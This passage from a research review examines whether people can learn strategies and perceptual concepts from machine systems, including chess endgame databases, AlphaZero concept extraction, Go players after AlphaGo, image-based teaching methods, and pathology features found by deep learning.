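The limit and its confirmation therefore came from the same experiment, and both depend largely on people's difficulty with the same rule. People may also use more of a rule than they can write down, as learners of the striped discs did. A proper test would estimate the limit with one group and use it to predict how well a new group does with rules of three, four and five clauses.

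The formula adds little to this prediction. All three rules use the same templates, relations and maximum number of conditions, so comparing the sizes of their program spaces amounts to counting their clauses. Someone who guessed that two clauses are manageable and seven are too many would make the same prediction. The three-move rule also looks further ahead than the others, so the experiment can't show whether its length or its depth caused the harm.

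The written answers weakly support another claim, that explanations helped people describe the two-move strategy. Among online participants, 2 of 37 answers from the machine-taught group met the researchers' standard for high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the self-taught group. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality answer for a three-move win.

### Merging before sorting

If a long rule overwhelms people, a teacher can split it into parts and teach the simpler ones first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with merge sort, an efficient sorting method, in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Participants with no programming background sorted fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two pieces at a time.

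Merging combines two rows that are already in order into one. The learner compares the lightest remaining fruit in each row, takes the lighter one, and repeats. To sort eight fruits, she can merge single fruits into pairs, pairs into fours, and the two fours into a row of eight. This takes at most 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 weighings, while comparing every possible pair takes 28.

Some participants learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. Those who began with merging became better at sorting and rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies, which solve a problem by splitting it into smaller ones. When they also received explanations based on the machine's rules, they adapted their strategies and performed even better.

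The researchers attribute the benefit of this order to a smaller space of possible rules. A learner who already knows how to merge can treat merging as a single step when she looks for a way to sort. The formula from the Island Game gives a rough estimate of the reduction. Suppose a rule needs seven clauses, and a teacher can turn the first three into a named concept. Learning all seven at once means searching 32⁷, or about 34 billion, programs. If the lesson is split, the first stage has 32³ = 32,768 programs. In the second stage, the named concept adds a third relation to the original two, so each clause has 4 × 3³ = 108 possibilities, and the remaining four clauses have about 136 million. The two stages together have about 250 times fewer programs than the single lesson.

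The number of examples needed would fall much less. In the standard bound that Ai, Langer and colleagues use, it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules, and in this illustration the logarithm falls by less than a quarter. If the order of teaching makes a large difference to people, much of the benefit may come from having fewer things to keep in mind at once, as with chunks in working memory.

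People still had to help turn the learned rules into readable explanations. In 2025 Ai, Langer, Ute Schmid and Muggleton tried to automate this step by having language models describe learned logic programs in ordinary English. Other language models, with some checks by people, rated these explanations above both hand-made templates and a directly prompted language model's output. But the explanations did not significantly improve people's performance in an experiment across three related tasks. The researchers suggested that such thorough explanations may overwhelm people when the problem is simple. They could test this by giving one group the full explanation and another only the one or two most important conditions, with the same examples for both.

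## What have game players learned from superhuman programs?

People could at least read the rules in the Island Game. Most strong game programs supply only moves, so a player who wants to learn from them has to work out the reasons herself. Chess players began trying to do this in the 1970s, when programmers first solved some simple endings completely.

### Perfect moves without reasons

An endgame database covers every position that can arise with a given set of pieces. Programmers build it backwards, through retrograde analysis. They start from the positions White has won and mark every position where White can move into one of them. Next they mark the positions where every Black move leads to a marked position, and they repeat the two steps until they find nothing new to mark. The finished database gives the best move in any position and the number of moves to the win, but no reason for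 the move.

The reasons why moves win are hard to extract even with three pieces on the board. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) returns to a 1998 study of king and pawn against king by Haworth and M. Velliste. White, to move, wins about three quarters of the roughly 82,000 positions. In one of them, with the white king on d1, a white pawn on c3 and the black king on f8, moving the white king diagonally to c2 wins, but moving it straight ahead to d2 only draws. Players explain such cases by "the opposition": when two kings face each other, the one that has to move must give way. Programmers who tried to turn ideas like this into a complete set of rules kept finding positions that their growing lists didn't cover.

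Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a database for the chess ending of queen against rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen, and the American champion Walter Browne bet that he could win it against Thompson's program. He had 50 moves, the limit under the rules of chess, to win from a position that perfect play wins in 31, and he failed. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. He had learned enough to win, though he still needed far more moves than perfect play requires.

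Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, analysed Browne's two games and 24 master games with the same pieces. He then wrote a version of the defending program that preferred moves people tend to answer badly. Volunteers made larger errors on average against it than against a standard database program. So the defence that postpones defeat longest against a perfect opponent is not always the hardest for people to beat. A teacher needs to know what people find hard, and a database doesn't contain that information.

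### John Roycroft and the two bishops

The most determined attempt to learn from a database involved the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. Since the 1850s, players had believed that the side with the knight could draw with a set-up near the corner. Thompson's database showed in 1983 that the bishops win from almost every position, although capturing the knight can take 66 moves.

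John Roycroft, a British authority on endgame studies, set out to master this ending from the database. Conditions were close to ideal, since he was already an expert, had months to study, and could check any move against the database. He learned to see the long win as a series of stages and became skilled at parts of it, but he couldn't play the whole of it reliably.

Later writers on computer chess describe attempts like his as only partly successful. He gained real skill, but neither he nor anyone else turned the database into a complete strategy that a person could remember, partly because for long stretches the bishops' moves have no purpose a player can name. Just as chess masters remember positions in chunks, they plan by grouping moves under headings such as "drive the king to the edge". A player who can't find a heading for twenty moves in a row has to remember each move separately.

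John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, set out to find such headings for other people. In three books published between 1992 and 1995, he covered more than twenty of the endings in Thompson's databases, picking out instructive positions and explaining them in terms that players already used. Haworth and Velliste considered the trilogy a prime example of what people could get from databases. Nunn expected that endgames would continue to be explained "in more human friendly terms".

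Ivan Bratko's group in Ljubljana tried to automate part of this work. In 2009 Matej Guid, Bratko and their colleagues studied the checkmate with king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which takes up to 33 moves and which strong players have failed to deliver. A chess teacher proposed goals, and a program compared them with the database. When the program found a position that the current goals handled badly, the teacher explained what was wrong in ordinary chess terms, and the program used the explanation to refine its rules.

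The result was a ranked list of goals. One goal near the top is to trap the king in a small area beside a corner of the bishop's colour, the only kind of corner where White can force mate. Preparatory goals, such as pushing the king to the edge, rank lower. The player pursues the highest-ranked goal that she can achieve within a few moves. Winning this way usually takes more moves than the database's shortest win, but a person can remember the list and apply it, so the list falls within Michie's human window.

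Neither Nunn nor Bratko's group compared their pupils with others taught from an ordinary textbook, so we don't know how much the database added. In both cases an expert supplied the concepts, and the database served mainly to catch mistakes. This approach can correct and sharpen human ideas about an ending, but it is less likely to reveal ideas that experts have no word for.

### Searching inside AlphaZero for new ideas

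Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in the machine's internal states instead of starting from chess vocabulary. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out possible continuations. The search selects one line of play and rejects many others. The researchers reasoned that if some concept explains this choice, it should be more strongly present in the network's activations along the chosen line than along the rejected ones.

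They represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each neuron in a layer. Write z⁺ for the activations after each move of the preferred line and z⁻ for those of a rejected line. They then looked for the list that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so the concept involves few neurons. In practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin, since otherwise setting all the weights to zero would satisfy every condition.

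Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the two lines have these activations:

| Step | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 4) | (2, 0, −2) |
| 2 | (4, 2, 1) | (2, 5, 1) | (2, −3, 0) |

The first neuron is higher in the preferred line at both steps. Each of the others separates the lines at only one step, so the solution with the least total weight puts it all on the first neuron. The real searches compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points, which left fewer solutions that fit by chance. The researchers also reversed the inequality to look for things that are lower in the preferred line, since a good plan may consist of preventing something.

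To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games covered more directions, even though its raw board positions covered fewer. This suggests that those layers may contain something that human games don't bring out, but the count measures only variety, and some of the extra directions may have nothing to do with good chess.

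Results from a different chess network suggest the same thing. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in the network's early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but in its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the human concepts may still be there in a form that their method couldn't detect.

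### Two filters before the grandmasters

The search produced many candidate concepts, most of which could have been accidents of the particular positions. For each one, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, positions whose best line of play satisfies the concept's conditions. To test whether the concept was teachable, they took a less developed version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play such positions well, trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if this network improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions. This filter rejected 97.6% of the candidates.

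For the novelty filter, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining concept's weights from the main directions in the activations for human games, and then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, the first filter would leave 24 and the second about 17.

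The 2025 version illustrates one of the surviving concepts with a position in which White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to the back row and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to recover, but it is the only way to keep an advantage. The researchers roughly describe the concept as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that any such label oversimplifies it, so they taught with examples and no verbal rule.

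### What the four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. They first attempted some without help, then studied others with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Likely number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
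| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4 of 12, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3 of 12, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 of 16, then 7 of 16 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, assuming the puzzles were divided equally among the stages. All four players improved, from a combined 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52, but the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The first player's result is the most striking because all five of his correct answers came in the final stage, which would happen about 2% of the time if they fell at random among his 24 test puzzles.

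Results for individual concepts are more mixed. On one, the score rose from none out of four to two out of four, and the researchers count that concept as learned. Another showed no such improvement. With only four puzzles before and four after, one lucky or careless answer moves a score by 25 percentage points, so either result is weak evidence by itself.

The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying other strong moves. The players also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, and the later ones may have been easier. The researchers could have checked this by giving two of the players the sets in the opposite order.

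The players may also have learned a simpler lesson than the concepts, that the obvious move in these puzzles is usually wrong. In the example with the queen, the natural capture is wrong and a strange-looking retreat is right. After seeing several such solutions, a grandmaster might score better just by choosing his second idea. Researchers could test for this shortcut with puzzles that look the same but in which the obvious move is correct.

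We also don't know how well people would learn the rejected concepts, because nobody showed them any. The teachability filter measured what an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn. A grandmaster with years of human chess experience might learn concepts that this pupil network couldn't, or fail to learn ones that it learned easily. The 97.6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, especially since many of the rejected candidates may not have been concepts at all.

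Schut and colleagues say in the 2025 version that the results "suggest an improvement", which is about as much as the scores support. The players' comments add a little evidence, showing that they appreciated AlphaZero's plans and could follow them. The concepts tended to combine familiar ideas in ways that human principles discourage. That would make them close to what a champion already knows, which may be why a handful of examples was enough.

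### A strategy that one person in 600 found

A much larger experiment had a proper comparison group. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,155 people online to play a short game on a network of 12 positions joined by 30 links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Players had ten moves to collect as many points as possible, and could see only the links leading out of their current position.

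Near the start, the best links were worth 200, so a player who always took the largest immediate reward could reach at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The links worth 400 lay behind at least three losses of 50. Someone who accepted those losses at once could earn up to

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

A score above 2,000 therefore showed that the player had found the better strategy.

The researchers organised the players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In 15 of them, three of the first-generation players were copies of a program that had learned the game by trial and error. The other 15 populations were all human. The program trained on 1,000 networks in about the time it took a person to practise on six.

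From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. She knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. She watched her chosen player's moves on four networks, repeated them and tried the same networks herself. Then she solved four new networks alone, and participants in the next generation could choose to learn from her moves.

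One of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose a machine to learn from. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine. The other six learned it and then lost it. The mixed populations' lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to about 229 in the last, but remained clear.

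This is better evidence than the grandmasters' scores because the all-human populations spent the same time learning from other people, every network was new to the player, and no machine was present in the later generations. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing, although nobody passed these notes on. These people had understood that early losses led to larger gains and weren't just copying a route.

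As with the disguised grandparents, though, people learned a familiar idea that they had failed to think of in this setting. Everybody knows that it can be worth giving something up now to get more later, and the strategy fits into one sentence. People missed it because they dislike losses and had time for only a few attempts. The researchers also made the strategy unusually dependable by discarding the roughly 9% of networks where taking the largest immediate reward worked better than seeking losses.

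### Hard to find and hard to pass on

The experiment is most useful for separating two kinds of difficulty. **Discovery difficulty** is how unlikely people are to find a strategy on their own. **Transmission difficulty** is how unlikely a learner is to pick it up from someone who already uses it. The parity rule for the 20 switches is extremely hard to discover from examples, but a teacher can explain it in one sentence.

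| Strategy or skill | Finding it | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking two in a line at noughts and crosses | easy | easy |
| Accepting early losses in the network game | one person in 600 | lasted in 9 of 15 populations |
| Winning with two bishops against a knight | players long thought it impossible from some positions | an expert managed it only in part |
| Predicting how proteins fold, as AlphaFold does | beyond people so far | no new human intuition yet |

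Brinkmann and colleagues use AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example of a discovery that people have so far used only as a tool. Their pilot experiments showed that the range of strategies people can usefully learn from machines can be narrow. People found the best strategy without the machines when it was simple, but couldn't learn it well enough to pass it on when it needed a long and exact series of moves.

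A simulation separately varied how hard a strategy was for people to discover and how hard it was to transmit. Machines made a lasting difference only when discovery was hard and transmission was at most moderately hard. The benefit also depended on learners imitating the most successful player. When simulated learners picked someone at random, the machines' strategy died out wherever people were unlikely to rediscover it.

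A strategy is more likely to survive when learners can choose whom to copy. Suppose each learner has a 70% chance of picking up a strategy. If it passes along a single chain of people, it survives four handovers with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If eight people try to learn it at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁸, or more than 99.99%, and the next generation can find that person by her score. A group can therefore keep a skill that most of its members fail to learn, so one pupil's failure is weak evidence that people can't learn it.

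Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo repeatedly failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, studied the method and in 2023 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program, without computer help during play. Human players had not found this weakness themselves, but Pelrine could learn it from recorded games. The method was a trick against one type of opponent, though, and would not have helped him much against a human professional.

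### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players began to study with superhuman programs soon after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play its famous move 37. After losing to a later version in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version 89–11.

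*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The study used a strong program to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move the program would have chosen, and treated a smaller gap as a better decision. Scientific American reports that decision quality stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017.

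Players also began to depart from known games earlier in play. Before AlphaGo, moves that nobody had played in the same situation were on average worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, such moves became more common and were associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues propose that the programs encouraged players to break with tradition and explore, which "may have improved their decision-making". They are right to say "may", because many things in professional Go changed in those years.

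In another analysis, Choi and colleagues date the improvement to the release of a free Go program in early 2017, which suggests that the program may have helped cause it. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises the results: move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

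South Korea's military service provided something close to an experiment, because Go players in the army had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. AlphaGo's published games were already available by then, so reading about its moves was apparently not enough. Players seem to have needed a program they could use to answer their own questions and correct their own mistakes. However, players in the army may also have had less time to practise, which would weaken the comparison.

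### Memorised moves or better understanding?

Players could have improved in this way by memorising the program's moves. A Go game always starts from an empty board, so the same openings recur, and a professional can study the program's replies to them at home. After AlphaGo, for example, many professionals began to invade corners very early, which teachers had long discouraged. A player can copy the invasion without knowing why it works.

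*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes evidence that fits this explanation. Over 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise after 2017. The growing number of new moves doesn't settle the question either, because a move counts as new if it is missing from earlier human games, even if a professional copied it from a program.

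The best argument that players gained understanding is that they improved even on moves they could not have copied from the program. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, summarising work by Shin's group, reports that about 40% of the improvement came from moves that matched the program's choice and about 60% from moves that differed from it. Players who had only memorised the program's moves shouldn't improve when they play different ones. But a memorised opening could explain part of this improvement, by leading to positions that are easier to play well.

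The ratings put the gains in proportion. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which analyses human games up to 2024, no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The standard formula turns that gap into an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)) ≈ 0.0006,

or about one win in 1,600 games. A rating this far above every human is only a rough figure, since programs earn it largely by playing one another. Still, professionals have clearly learned only a small part of what makes these programs strong, although some of that strength comes from fast search and not from anything a person could learn as a concept.

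Chess players show no similar jump. Bilalić and colleagues studied 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from the new neural-network programs. The exception was a marked gain among the youngest top players in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread. Chess players had been training with programs at least as strong as themselves for well over a decade before AlphaZero, whereas Go professionals had no such programs until 2016. Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but a player's style can change without his moves getting better on average.

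Researchers could test understanding more fairly by placing a few Go stones at random before the game starts, so that no memorised opening applies. They could then compare professionals who have trained with a program to equally rated ones who haven't. If the first group still chose better moves, they would have learned more than the program's answers. Players like those in the Korean army would suit the second group, if both groups had practised for the same number of hours.

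## Can people be trained to see what an image model sees?

A Go player can replay a program's game and try out alternatives. Someone learning from an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into kinds, usually gets only a label, such as "viceroy butterfly" or "high risk". She has the same picture as the network, but she doesn't know which part of it led to the label. Teachers can help by choosing which pictures she studies, highlighting regions, or generating pairs of pictures that differ only in what separates one kind from another.

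### Choosing pictures and highlighting regions

A program that chooses pictures needs some model of the person it teaches, as with the forgetful pupil in the last experiment on optimal teaching sets. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, used a model pupil who starts with one rule picked at random from a hundred. She keeps it as long as it gives the right answer. When it fails, she switches to another, favouring rules that have done well so far. Each mistake multiplies a rule's weight by

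1 / (1 + e^(α × c))

where c is how confidently the rule gave the wrong answer, and α is how consistently the pupil follows her current rule. The researchers set α to 0.5. A mistake made with confidence 2 then cuts a rule's weight to 27%, while one made with confidence 0.2 cuts it only to 48%. The program builds the lesson one picture at a time, always adding the picture that most reduces the mistakes it expects this pupil to make. It also prefers typical pictures and ones with clear highlights.

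The highlights came from a network trained on the same kind of picture. At each position, the program multiplied the network's activations by their weights for the correct label and added the results. Positions with a high total appeared bright. The screen switched between the plain picture and the highlighted one every half-second.

Mac Aodha and colleagues recruited about 40 people online for each combination of teaching method and material. Each person guessed the labels of 20 pictures, with feedback, and then labelled 20 new ones without feedback or highlights.

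| Material | Guessing | Random pictures | Random, with highlights | Chosen pictures | Chosen, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 20% | 65.2% | 67.3% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| Eye scans, healthy or with one of two conditions | 33% | 51.1% | 62.6% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| Three handwritten Chinese characters | 33% | 47.1% | 58.9% | 51.9% | 46.4% |

Highlights helped most with the eye scans and the characters. The scans are cross-sections of the retina, all aligned the same way, so the network could mark the signs of disease precisely. People who saw only labels had just as many scans to learn from, so a lack of examples doesn't explain their lower scores. Like the beginners who sorted chicks, they seem to have needed to know where to look. Highlights may also have kept people looking longer, since learners had to wait at least two seconds after each answer but could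 take more time.

For the butterflies, the best method beat random pictures by only three points. Many people still confused the three similar species at the end, and Mac Aodha and colleagues suggest that these learners needed a longer lesson.

The chosen pictures failed with the Chinese characters. The fourth picture in the lesson was an untidy version of the character people had just seen, and most of them got it wrong. They also did worse on that character in the final test. The program had used the network's activations to judge which pictures were similar, but people see different similarities. The researchers therefore asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, used their answers to rebuild the model pupil, and rated the clarity of the highlights by hand. With the new lesson, learners scored 65.4%, the best result for the characters. The researchers changed both the pupil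 and the ratings, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

### Birds with swapped parts

A highlight on a bird's neck doesn't show the learner what is special about the neck. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) adds a comparison by pairing a region in one photograph with a region in a photograph of another species. The regions are chosen so that replacing the first with the second would make the network more likely to identify the bird as the second species. The learner can see, for example, that a bird would look more like a red-faced cormorant if its neck looked like the one in the second photograph. People who studied such pairs along with ordinary examples identified birds better than people who studied the examples alone.

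An unrestricted search can pair a wing with a beak, which confuses people even if the pairing changes the network's answer. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) found that people learned more when the two regions showed the same part of the body. The researchers picked images on which their method matched parts much better than earlier methods did, so the benefit is probably smaller on typical images.

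### Making a near-copy of a picture

Even with matched parts, two photographs differ in pose, lighting and background. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, avoid these differences by generating the second picture from the first. They use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. The result depends on the noise and on a code, a list of numbers that describes what the picture should show. Another network, CLIP, produces such codes from existing pictures.

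One of their tests used simulated images of gas around black holes. In one kind of simulation, MAD, strong magnetic fields hold back the gas, and in the other, SANE, they don't. Astronomers had no established list of visual differences between the two. To turn a MAD picture into a SANE one, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the codes of labelled pictures of both kinds, and average them for each kind.
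2. Subtract the MAD average from the SANE average to get a direction.
3. Work out the noise from which the generator would rebuild one particular MAD picture.
4. Add the direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, to that picture's own code.
5. Run the generator again with the old noise and the new code.

Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the averages are (0.7, 0.5) for MAD and (0.5, 0.7) for SANE. The direction from MAD to SANE is then (−0.2, 0.2). At a strength of 2, the edit changes a picture's code from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 1.0). The old noise preserves most of the original picture, and the new code changes the features that distinguish the two kinds. If the edit is too strong, the researchers can skip some early steps to keep the result closer to the original.

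The altered black holes had more uniform wisps of gas and a fainter photon ring, the circle of light around the centre. Black hole experts had not identified these differences before.

Chiquier and colleagues then tested three groups of ten students on black holes and on two similar-looking butterflies, the monarch and the viceroy. Everyone studied for three minutes, then labelled 50 pictures. One group spent all three minutes on ordinary labelled pictures. The other two groups spent one minute on those and two on videos in which a real picture turned into its altered version. The table gives the average scores. Guessing would average 50%.

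| Study material | Black holes | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Labelled pictures and videos from a competing method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| Labelled pictures and videos from the new method | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The new method raised scores by 12 points for black holes and 26 for butterflies, and both differences were statistically significant. Every group studied for the same three minutes, so extra study time can't explain the gains. People who saw only labelled pictures had trouble learning the distinction even though the pictures were in plain view, and better examples largely solved the problem. The groups were small, though, and the researchers assumed the students had no prior knowledge instead of testing them before the lesson. The test came straight after the lesson, so we don't know how long the skill lasted.

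The competing method is a useful control because its videos were just as novel to watch. With butterflies, both methods changed a separate classifier's answer every time, but people learned nothing extra from the competing one. A picture can therefore change a classifier's answer without being useful for teaching. The competing method's pictures differed more from the originals (0.289 against 0.218 on a measure of visual difference), so learners probably still had to work out which changes mattered.

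Averaging can also mislead learners. When the researchers turned photographs of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in humid ones, the method changed the background more than the plant. Someone who studied those videos might learn to recognise the habitat and do well on similar photographs, but she would not be able to identify the grass in a pot.

The students learned a difference between two labelled kinds of picture. The direction came from averages of CLIP codes, and the classifiers only selected which pairs to show, so a particular butterfly classifier may rely on something other than the difference the students learned.

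### Naming what an algorithm found in mug shots

People have also used generated pictures to find a new description. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how judges in North Carolina decide whether to jail defendants before trial. An algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the variation in these decisions that the researchers could predict.

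To find out what the algorithm had learned, the researchers generated faces and gradually altered them to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. They then asked people who knew nothing about the algorithm to describe how the faces differed. Bocconi University's *When well groomed face keeps you out jail*, an account of a talk on the study, reports that over 30% of participants named "well groomed". A second trait, "heavy-faced", also emerged. Both traits correlated with the judges' real decisions, even after the researchers accounted for demographics and for facial traits that psychologists had already studied.

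Nobody knew that how well-groomed a face looked helped to predict who would be jailed. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that even experts didn't know it tacitly. Neither the display nor people's ability to learn the concept was the obstacle, because everyone knows what a well-groomed face looks like and a mug shot shows it plainly. As in the network game with early losses, people already had the idea but didn't know to apply it here.

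The study shows that people could describe part of the distinction, but it didn't train them to predict judges' decisions, so it doesn't show whether they could apply the distinction to new faces. The traits they named are only part of the signal, because the algorithm's share of the predictable variation also includes everything else it found in the pixels. An altered face can change in several ways at once, and viewers will tend to mention the changes they have words for.

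### A pattern in colon cancer

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a system on microscope slides from 3,652 patients with colorectal cancer. It learned to predict who would die of the disease without being given a list of signs to look for. They tested it on two other groups, of 1,239 and 738 patients.

They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died within five years than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The system scored 0.698 on the first set and 0.686 on the second, so it was informative but far from reliable.

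The signs that doctors already use, such as how deep the tumour has grown and whether it has reached the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the system's scores. To explain more of the variation, Wulczyn and colleagues used another network to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of each group in a patient's slides together explained 73% of the variation in one set and 80% in the other. Ten of the groups alone explained 57% and 61%.

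Pathologists then looked at samples from these ten groups and described them. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature. People recognised it in patches with 87.0–95.5% accuracy. Pathologists already know what tumour cells and fat look like, so learners only had to recognise a new combination of the two.

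The feature also predicted survival by itself. The table compares its AUC with the system's. The last column gives the feature's gain over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a percentage of the system's gain. For the first set, this is (0.661 − 0.5) / (0.698 − 0.5), or 81%.

| Patients | Whole system | Feature alone | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.698 | 0.661 | 81% |
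| Second set | 0.686 | 0.682 | 98% |

These high shares depend on a computer's measurement of how much of the feature each slide contained. They also don't show that the feature makes up most of what the system responds to, because two different signs can predict the same deaths. Among patients in the second set whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, the feature alone did better than the whole system (0.682 against 0.655), which would be impossible if the figure measured a part of the system's signal. The variation in scores is the better guide to what the system encodes, and even all 200 groups left 20–27% of it unexplained.

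In 2023 Vincenzo L'Imperio and colleagues tested whether pathologists could use the feature without a computer. Two pathologists scored slides from 258 colon cancer patients at another hospital, and they agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. After the researchers adjusted for the stage of the cancer, patients who had any of the feature died at about one and a half times the rate of those who had none. This is good evidence that pathologists can see a useful sign unaided, although the study had no group taught with other material and compared the pathologists' scores with survival, not with the original system's scores.

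Pathologists might have found the sign eventually. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a similar pattern of contact between tumour and fat cells that pathologists had noticed themselves. The main obstacle to finding it was probably the amount of information a person would have had to take in. There were 27,300 training slides, and a pathologist who examines a slide usually learns what happened to the patient only years later, if ever. Once the researchers had reduced this material to a page of sample patches, people could easily recognise the sign.

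A short name may still cover several patterns. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* found a related group of patches containing fat, inflamed tissue and only occasional tumour cells. The paper warns that a machine-made group can mix so many features that no precise definition fits every patch. A pathologist who learns the name and the typical cases might therefore classify less typical patches differently from the machine.

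### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists knew of no sign of sex in the retina and had no reason to look for one. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then came close, with an AUC of 0.93. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a review, reports that this network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source, so it may have relied partly on features specific to the original collection.

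Heatmaps gave only a rough idea of what the networks used. Poplin's team found that the highlighted areas were often the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels. Ilanchezian (2021) noted that the evidence was still inconclusive. A highlighted optic disc could mean that the network used its size, shape, colour or edge.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used highlights only to generate guesses. The team, from Ipek Oruc's laboratory in Vancouver, trained its own network, studied visualisations of what it responded to, and listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in 400 more. If all 14 guesses were false, on average fewer than one would pass the first test at the usual 5% threshold, so the five that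 passed both tests are unlikely to all be flukes.

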